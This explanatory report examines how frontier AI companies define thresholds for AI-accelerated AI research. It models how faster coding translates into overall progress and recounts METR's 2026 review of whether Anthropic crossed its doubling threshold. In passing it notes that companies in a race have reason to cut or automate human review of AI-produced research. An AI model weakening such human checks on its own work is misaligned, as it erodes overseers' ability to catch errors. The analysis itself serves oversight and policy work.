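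The new test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single ...". Readers soon noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity, and the second is a much easier test to meet. On April 2, in version 3.1, Anthropic settled on the rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities, and added that doubling the work put into research does not necessarily double progress.

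Version 3.1 also changed the baseline, which had been the years 2018 to 2024, to the pace that Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. The threshold can be reached in two ways. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, if it is plausible that automation is a substantial cause and if the trend could lead to further acceleration.

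Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps both routes but makes the second harder to meet. Progress must be double the pace expected without AI and also double the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help. Further acceleration must now seem likely, not just possible. Anthropic made the change after discussing a case in which progress was steady or slowing, yet far faster than it would have been without AI. It decided that such a case should not count because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

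### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The definition describes uplift by analogy and gives no number. Such an assistant might double the output of a researcher who spends most days coding but make little difference to one who mostly reads and plans.

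OpenAI's Critical level means that AI R&D is fully automated, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. The early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is that AI produces a generation of model improvement in one fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This measure counts only elapsed time, regardless of how many people or chips are at work. OpenAI gives the example of a generation like the step from its model o1 to o3 taking four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

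The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is substantially faster than it was from 2020 to 2024 (for example, twice as fast). It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

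| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | How long the speed must last | Observed, expected or possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, entry-level researcher | Replacement of a person, not a speed | An entry-level remote researcher | Not applicable | Possible: an ability is enough |
| Anthropic 2025, dramatic acceleration | Overall capability, as effective compute | Average pace, 2018 to 2024 | One year | Observed or projected |
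| Anthropic, February 2026 | Unclear: overall capability or uplift | 2018 to 2024 | One year | Possible: what a model could do |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Overall capability | Expected pace today without AI | Not stated | Observed or expected |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall capability | Expected pace today without AI, and the fastest earlier pace over three or more model generations | Not stated | Observed or expected |
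| OpenAI High | Uplift | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Not stated | Unclear: the model's "impact" |
| OpenAI Critical, speed test | Overall capability, per model generation | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Several months | Observed |
| OpenAI Critical, agent test | Replacement, not a speed | Human research scientists | Not applicable | Possible |
| Google DeepMind acceleration | Overall capability | 2020 to 2024 | Not stated | Observed |
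| Google DeepMind automation | Replacement of a team, not a speed | The team's total cost | Not applicable | Possible |

No company uses code output as a threshold, and none uses algorithmic progress on its own. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a doubling of overall progress, but they measure it against different baselines, and OpenAI's speed test requires a fivefold acceleration. A company could pass one firm's threshold long before it reached another's.

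### Why honest readers can disagree

Two people may agree on every fact and still disagree because they use different baselines. The table below compares three invented laboratories. Each used to improve its models ninefold a year in effective compute, as Anthropic defines it, with chips and algorithms each contributing a factor of three. At the first, AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress. At the second and third, AI doubles it, but the second has run out of new chips and the third is buying them twice as fast as before.

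| Laboratory | Earlier pace | Expected pace now without AI | Actual pace | Speed-up over earlier pace | Speed-up over expected pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow as before | 9-fold a year | 9-fold | 81-fold | 2 | 2 |
| No new chips | 9-fold a year | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 | 2 |
| Chips grow twice as fast | 9-fold a year | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2 | 1.33 |

Google DeepMind compares progress only with a past period, so the first and third laboratories would count as having doubled their speed under its definition. The first and second would count under Anthropic's April 2026 wording, and only the first under its July wording. The expected pace without AI is a guess, so two careful people could also disagree about how to classify the third laboratory.

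News reports also change the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. AP (2026) reported the finding as development around twice as fast as "a year ago". A year before the report was November 2025, after METR's faster period began, so a reader who took this literally might find hardly any speed-up. METR's baseline also includes some AI use. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and if coding agents were already speeding up research by that summer, the comparison understates AI's total effect.

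The length of the measurement matters because progress comes in jumps with each new model. If a company's models usually improve ninefold a year, and one year all of that improvement comes from releases in the first six months, the pace over those months is 81-fold a year, double the usual rate. The pace over the full year is unchanged. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' progress in one, but doesn't specify how many months of evidence would show it. OpenAI requires several months, but a reader still has to decide when a generation begins and ends. OpenAI released the first o1 model in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released it in April 2025. The gap between the two is about 14 weeks if measured to o3's announcement and about 31 if measured to its release, so one fifth of it is about three weeks or six.

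Other differences come from words about likelihood. A 40 percent chance that a trend will lead to even greater acceleration meets the condition in Anthropic's April wording, which requires that the trend "could" do so. It does not meet the condition in the July wording, which requires that this seem likely. "Plausible" and "substantially attributable" are also open to interpretation. Google DeepMind's description of an AI that can do the work of "any team" could mean that it can replace at least one team, or that it can replace whichever team the company names.

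Whether a company has met a threshold can depend entirely on whether expectations count. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, judging by the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with a document from the day before, in which the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, although this was uncertain. Zinner explains that the two statements can both be true because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research. An inspector whose rule counted only observed speed would have had to ignore the forecast.

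Anthropic can tolerate this ambiguity because its policy makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for judgement calls about what the text means. The company can also change the wording, and published three versions of this threshold between February and July 2026. Governments that signed a treaty with the same wording would have no such officer unless they appointed one together, and each could in good faith prefer the reading that kept its own laboratories within the limit.

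## Working out how much faster tasks speed up AI progress

Anthropic's engineers merge many times more code than they did in 2024, yet in August 2026 the company estimated that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. Both can be true because a gain in one task shrinks at each step on the way to a better model. Faster coding speeds up only the coding part of a researcher's job. Faster researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Better models also come from larger training runs, not just better methods. Simple arithmetic can estimate how much of the gain remains after each step, though economists disagree about several of the numbers.

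### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 40 hours of a researcher's time, 20 for writing code and 20 for everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding 8 times as fast, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the rest still takes 20. The researcher finishes in 22.5 hours instead of 40, which is about 1.78 times as fast.

To get the general rule, call the old total time 1. Let p be the share of that time that AI accelerates and s the factor by which it does so. The untouched work still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated work takes p/s. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

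S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel. If coding is half of a researcher's work (p = 0.5), coding 8 times as fast speeds up the whole project 1.78 times, and coding 45 times as fast speeds it up 1.96 times. On a 40-hour project, going from 8 to 45 saves only about two more hours. Even if the code appeared instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so faster coding can at most double the researcher's pace.

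One half is a reasonable guess for coding's share, as it is roughly the median of what people suggested when Kwa (2026) asked them. In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), two of the eight researchers interviewed described their work in a way that suggested agents could take over half or more of it. One interviewee warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the hours saved would imply.

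Solving the formula for p gives the share of the work that AI must accelerate to reach a given target.

| Target speed-up | Share needed if AI does the work instantly | If AI does it 45 times as fast | If AI does it 8 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 50% | 51% | 57% |
| 5x | 80% | 82% | 91% |
| 10x | 90% | 92% | Impossible |

A better AI system can therefore speed up research by doing its existing tasks faster, which raises s, or by taking on new tasks, which raises p. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both effects. As technology improves, each unit of compute yields more AI research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Because the tasks in this model depend on one another, the human tasks limit how much speeding up the automated ones can help, and only a smaller share of human tasks raises that limit.

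### Cheap code changes the work

Amdahl's law assumes that the work each project requires stays the same. If coding takes up half of a project's time, then speeding up coding alone lets a researcher finish at most twice as many projects, which need at most twice as much code. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, so the amount of code per project must have grown. Either they write more code for each piece of research because code now takes less time to write, or the same tasks now produce longer code.

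Kwa's analysis of July 2026 allows for the change of recipe. It assumes that researchers divide their time between coding and other work in whatever way gets the most research done. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that expresses how easily one input can stand in for another. At 0 the inputs work only in a fixed ratio, like frames and wheels for bicycles, which is the case that Amdahl's law describes. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the formula is short:

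uplift = (increase in code output)^(coding's share of time before AI)

With an eightfold increase and a share of one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Other elasticities give nearly the same answer.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Hourly coding speed-up needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
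| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |

If code replaces other work easily, researchers move most of their day into coding, and a modest hourly gain is enough to produce all the extra code. If code is a poor replacement, they move time out of coding, and only an enormous hourly gain could have produced so much code. The two effects nearly cancel for the spring figure, but only because that increase is close to eightfold. Applied to the 45-fold increase that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 12 at an elasticity of 2. An inspector could therefore learn very little by using the method on the third-quarter figure, although it worked for the spring one.

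The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa tried a middle value of 1.83, which cuts the real increase in code to 4.4-fold, and also assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. These changes gave an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers also use AI to write things they would not have written by hand, such as a chart of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and some of them enjoy coding with AI enough to do too much of it. If AI code is 50% longer than human code and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is about 2.7-fold and the uplift is 1.6.

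Correcting some other omissions would raise the estimate. Kwa's figures assume that AI gives no help outside coding, and even a 1.3-fold speed-up on other work would raise the 2.83 figure to 3.22. His central estimate is about 2.5. A range from 1.6 to 3.2 fits the evidence for the second quarter, which is below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported.

### Review becomes the slow part

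Faster coding also gives people more changes to review, and each review may take longer. Chan and colleagues point out that AI may make more errors than human researchers, that people may find those errors harder to notice, and that some automated results may rest on mathematics unfamiliar to the person checking them.

The 40-hour project can include this. Say that 5 of the 20 hours outside coding go on reviewing code.

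| What changes | Coding | Review | Other work | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 1x |
| Coding 8 times as fast | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 22.5 | 1.78x |
| The same, but review takes twice as long | 2.5 | 10 | 15 | 27.5 | 1.45x |
| The same, but nobody reviews | 2.5 | 0 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.29x |
| AI does everything except review, instantly | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 8x |

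The more of the project AI takes over, the more human review limits the pace. When AI only codes, dropping review raises the speed-up from 1.78 to 2.29. When AI does everything except review, review alone limits the laboratory to 8 times its old pace, and a company in a race has a strong reason to shorten it or hand it to another AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track how researchers divide their time and check afterwards how many errors reviewers missed. These records would help show whether a laboratory sped up by working better or by checking less.

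### Compute as a second limit

Researchers need chips as well as time. If AI multiplies the research labour in a laboratory by ten and the number of chips stays the same, ten times as many ideas compete for the same experiments. Economists describe such cases with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, each measured relative to today, and let Y be the resulting pace of algorithmic progress. With equal weight on the two inputs:

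Y = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is again an elasticity of substitution, but now between labour and compute. With ten times the labour and unchanged compute, Y is 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5, 2.7 at 0.8 and 3.2 at 1. At 0.5, ρ is −1, so Y = 1 / (0.05 + 0.5). At 0.8, ρ is −0.25, so Y = (0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5)^−4, where 0.56 is 10^−0.25. At 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K.

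| Elasticity between labour and compute | Pace with 10x labour | Pace with 100x labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 5.3x | 16x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work accelerated, and the ceiling is again 2. Small differences in elasticity hardly matter when labour grows a little, but their effect becomes very large as labour keeps growing. With ten times the labour, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the pace by about half, while with unlimited labour it multiplies the pace by eight.

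AI labour also uses chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless a laboratory buys more chips, running more AI researchers leaves fewer for their experiments.

### The dispute over elasticity

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that the bottleneck is strong in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in AI research, so they looked at the rest of the economy, where the two are often complements. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. With equal weights, this puts the ceiling at about 5 times the present pace. They expected any acceleration driven by software alone to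 die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

In reply, Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists estimate these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods are also higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, which fast AI researchers might do in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. When eight AI researchers were asked to imagine that every colleague was as good as the best, their median guess was that progress would be 6 times as fast.

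Davidson's most important reply is that researchers are limited by the number of experiments they can run, and each experiment comes to need less compute. If a better method halves the compute needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. A sceptic can answer that only tests close in size to the largest models count, and that these don't come to need a smaller share of a company's chips. Davidson responds that the number of such tests the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. He puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which with equal weights means a ceiling of 32 or higher.

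The only direct estimate is inconclusive because it depends heavily on how compute is measured. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over these years, and if companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, the two must be easy to substitute for each other. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier-size experiments it could pay for. These experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries because frontier models had grown so much, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is not statistically different from 0, which would mean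 that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

The data are thin, with 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute that year and final training runs only 10 percent. An error in the ratio of research to training compute would not matter if it were the same every year, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

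Another argument, from Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, asks the reader to imagine a laboratory with the usual compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects it to make much less progress, they argue, should expect a laboratory with many fast automated researchers to make much more. Under the CES formula, this inference can fail when the elasticity is low, because losing labour then slows progress much more than adding labour speeds it up. At an elasticity of 1, a tenth of the labour cuts the pace to 0.32 times normal and ten times the labour raises it to 3.2 times normal, so the argument works. At 0.5, a tenth of the labour cuts the pace to 0.18 times normal, while ten times the labour raises it only to 1.8 times normal.

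Better research taste weakens the bottleneck, and its effect is easier to measure. A researcher who picks better experiments gets more from each chip, which acts like an increase in compute. If Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold saving in chip time on TasteVal carried over to a whole laboratory, ten times the labour at an elasticity of 0.5 would speed up progress 3.7 times instead of 1.8, and the ceiling on the speedup would rise from 2 to 4.6. Most frontier research can't be scored as quickly as TasteVal's tasks, so a laboratory would probably gain less.

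### Bottlenecks outside the formula

AI progress depends on compute for training runs as well as for experiments. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho argues that much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress comes from making training runs bigger, because some methods help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. The larger advantage required no new invention. If most gains are of this kind, a laboratory that stops enlarging its training runs will see its progress slow, however many researchers it has.

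This also weakens Davidson's point about the past ten years. Progress may have continued despite fewer large experiments because training runs kept growing, so those years do not prove that labour can replace compute. But Ho's evidence is also limited, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper behind them extrapolates the trend to 10^23. Better training data may explain much of the progress instead, and AI researchers might be able to produce it without larger runs.

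Ho's and Davidson's estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could multiply effective compute by 100,000 within a year. Ho gives about 15 percent for software progress of the same size. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) rule out such progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, but this follows from their model's assumption that spending on compute drives algorithmic progress.

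Time also limits how much extra labour can speed up research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that no number of engineers could make twice as productive in ten minutes, because they have to test each change before choosing the next. AI research has the same problem, since later steps of a training run depend on earlier ones and a million agents need to avoid repeating one another's work. The usual formulas ignore this and assume that adding labour always speeds up progress. This is one reason to distinguish uplift from headcount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold uplift as worth as much to a company as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock. Four times as many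 employees would be worth less, because some would duplicate others' work.

Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same period, to find the point at which extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. A treaty body with access to laboratories could use either method.

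### From better methods to better models

The last step is easier. Methods and training compute contribute side by side, so their growth adds up and there is no ceiling like Amdahl's. If m is the share of overall progress that comes from methods, and AI makes that part a times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = (1 − m) + m × a

With m at one half, this matches Anthropic's ninefold example, in which algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast to double the overall pace. The share m is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from methods, that puts m at about 0.42, and algorithmic progress would have to become 3.4 times as fast to double the overall pace. Ho thinks methods and data together gain about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. That would put m at about 0.6 and reduce the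 required speedup in algorithmic progress to 2.7 times.

The table combines all the steps for coding that is 8 times as fast. It assumes that the elasticity between labour and compute is 1, that the chips for experiments are unchanged, and that methods supply half of progress.

| Step | Same recipe for each project (Amdahl's law) | Recipe changes (elasticity 1 between code and other work) |
|---|---|---|
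| Coding speed | 8x | 8x |
| Researcher uplift | 1.78x | 2.83x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.33x | 1.68x |
| Overall capability | 1.17x | 1.34x |

An eightfold gain in coding becomes a gain of about a sixth to a third in overall progress. These formulas therefore predict less than a doubling, as Anthropic estimated. Kwa reached a higher figure for the final step by using a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speeds up by labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of 1.77, and a doubling needs an uplift of 3.5. But if the rule covers only the search for better methods, and growing training runs still supply half of progress, doubling overall progress needs an uplift of about 7.4.

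A threshold tied to AI's contribution leaves out the speedup from added compute. Using the rule of thumb, Kwa calculates that if a company had 8 times the compute in two years and an uplift of 3.5, its research would be 5.1 times as fast. AI would contribute a factor of exactly 2 to that speedup.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

The same disputed numbers determine whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, must add to research effort for that to happen. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Opus 4.7. If algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both triple each year, each point has to raise research productivity by 15 percent.

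Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineering was uncertain and possibly nil. If AI had no effect then and staff uplift has since reached 4, uplift has grown by about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they expect the return per point to be rising.

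That conclusion depends heavily on the threefold figure. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho believes, and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7 percent and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But the figure of 4 measures only AI's effect on people's work, and research also needs compute. The 0.55 rule of thumb converts it to about 5 percent a point, which is below the lower threshold too. Two reasonable changes to the inputs each reverse the answer, so a treaty cannot rest on this test yet.

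### The same automation at different speeds

A laboratory that has reached automated research direction might run 100 times its former research labour on the same chips. If half of progress comes from methods and the elasticity between labour and compute is 0.5, it improves its models 1.5 times as fast as before. It improves them 3.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.8, 5.5 times at 1, and 18 times at Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58. An inspector could establish who sets the goals, chooses the methods and judges the results, and still not know which of these speed-ups the laboratory had.

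A ban on a degree of automation therefore controls who makes the decisions, but its effect on speed depends on chip supply and on facts that no government knows. A laboratory that stops at automated engineering but doubles the growth of its training compute can overtake a fully automated rival whose chip supply has stalled.

A limit on the share of work AI may do would need the most exact measurement at high levels of automation, where a breach would be most dangerous. Under Amdahl's law, raising the automated share from 50 to 55 percent increases the maximum speedup from 2 to 2.2 times, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent increases it from 10 to 20 times. Estimates such as Anthropic's 26 percent are far less exact than such a limit would require.

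A required human step limits speed more predictably. In the 40-hour project, requiring a person to spend 5 hours on review limits the laboratory to 8 times its old pace, however good the AI becomes and whatever the elasticity between labour and compute. The limit holds only if the same work still gets the same amount of review. A company could group its research into larger projects with fewer reviews, much as Anthropic's researchers changed how they worked when code became easier to produce, so the rule would also have to define how much work one review may cover.

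## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed: Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders can seldom judge whether a company has crossed its own threshold, because the formulas that convert faster coding into faster progress require inputs that only a laboratory has. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, came close in 2026. Anthropic had adopted a threshold of AI progress at double its former pace, and METR examined the company's reasoning from outside in the spring and from inside in the autumn. Between February and November, Anthropic changed its answer on whether it had crossed the threshold from no to not quite, and then to yes.

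### February to May: a sound conclusion from a weak argument

Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold. In its February risk report, it argued that this model and all its weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument drew on tests of how well AI does research tasks, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. The public saw only summaries of this evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen some of the underlying material through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

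METR found in May that Anthropic's argument did not support its conclusion. It criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. That was a serious gap because the threshold Anthropic adopted that month concerned speed.

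METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in the original report alone. By May it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. Part of the evidence that justified Anthropic's conclusion therefore did not exist when the company reached it. A government that needed an answer before a company started using a model could not have waited for that evidence.

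METR (2026) published a better survey in May. It asked people how much more value they produced because they had AI tools, and to estimate the same figure for a year earlier and a year later. It also asked how they divided their working time, how much they used AI for each activity, and how much money they would accept to give the tools up. Somebody who reports a threefold gain but would give them up for a small sum has probably exaggerated. Anthropic's surveys were smaller and less detailed. When the company reported the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview in April, Redwood Research asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it, and suggested that Anthropic say so if it thought the survey meant little.

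### August: one estimate in two versions

Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August. Benzinga reported that the company's models were now writing a "large majority" of the code it merged. Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The report also covered an internal system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic did not plan to release it.

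METR later read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public statement that the company was "not yet" at two was accurate, since its central estimate was just below two. But the statement left out how close the company thought it was, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. People inside the company knew that a small error in the estimate could reverse the published answer, which an outsider in August would reasonably have taken for a clear no.

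METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on November 5, 2026. It agreed with the August report that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because Anthropic intended the threshold as an early warning, to be crossed before the danger became serious.

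Anthropic was not required to have this part of the report reviewed externally when it came out. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of its shareholders, could have requested an external review and had not.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's closer examination ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which over eleven weeks comes to roughly half a year of one person's work. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also supplied measurements from different stages of training, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of the assessment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating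 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. It did learn the date each model became available to most employees, which matters because a model can start speeding up research long before the public hears of it, or without ever being released to the public.

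METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. These terms were better than those for METR's earlier review of the August report's section on misbehaving models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication altogether, although it made no redactions. That review also relied only on the company's internal report.

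*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its evaluations, but accepts free use of the companies' models. One member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public still has only the company's own account of the split.

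### One index, several speeds

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker. A model earns more credit for passing a test that most others fail, and models that took different tests can be placed on one scale if results from enough other models connect those tests. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results link Anthropic's tests to the public ones, so AECI scores cannot be compared with scores on Epoch AI's index.

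The measured speed-up is the slope of a line through the recent scores divided by the slope of a line through the older ones, so it depends on where the second line begins. Anthropic tried several starting points in April, when it assessed Mythos Preview, and *Over eight months of progress in two* compares two of them. If the break comes at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it comes at Opus 4.6, released little more than two months later, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The line after the later break covers only two months of releases, and one unusually good model determines its slope. In April, a company testing for a doubling could have been below or above the threshold depending on which of two neighbouring models it chose as the break.

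METR got its figure of 1.9 by placing the break at October 2025 and including internal models. By November there was a full year of scores after the break, so the figure is much stronger evidence than the April comparison. Mowshowitz notes that with the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate had otherwise stayed the same. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an Anthropic model report, to 1.9.

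A one-time jump may still explain part of the rise. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fit the data quite well. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change in growth rate, but a jump combined with faster growth is harder to rule out.

| Analyst and method | Speed-up over the earlier rate |
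|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models, break at October 2025 | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, same models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, one jump at Mythos and a steeper line after it | 1.63 |
| Anthropic in April, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic in April, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make their later growth look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The true acceleration could also be higher than the measured one, because further improvement barely raises the index as models approach full marks on more of the tests.

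All these figures come from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which examined an earlier acceleration, warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

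### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Under Anthropic's policy, fast progress crosses the threshold only if AI is a substantial cause. In April the company thought it was not. The Mythos Preview documentation, in a passage posted on a forum by andsoitis, attributes the acceleration to particular advances by human researchers, who had no meaningful help from the models of the time. In November METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. The two views can be consistent. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and AI may since have become the main cause.

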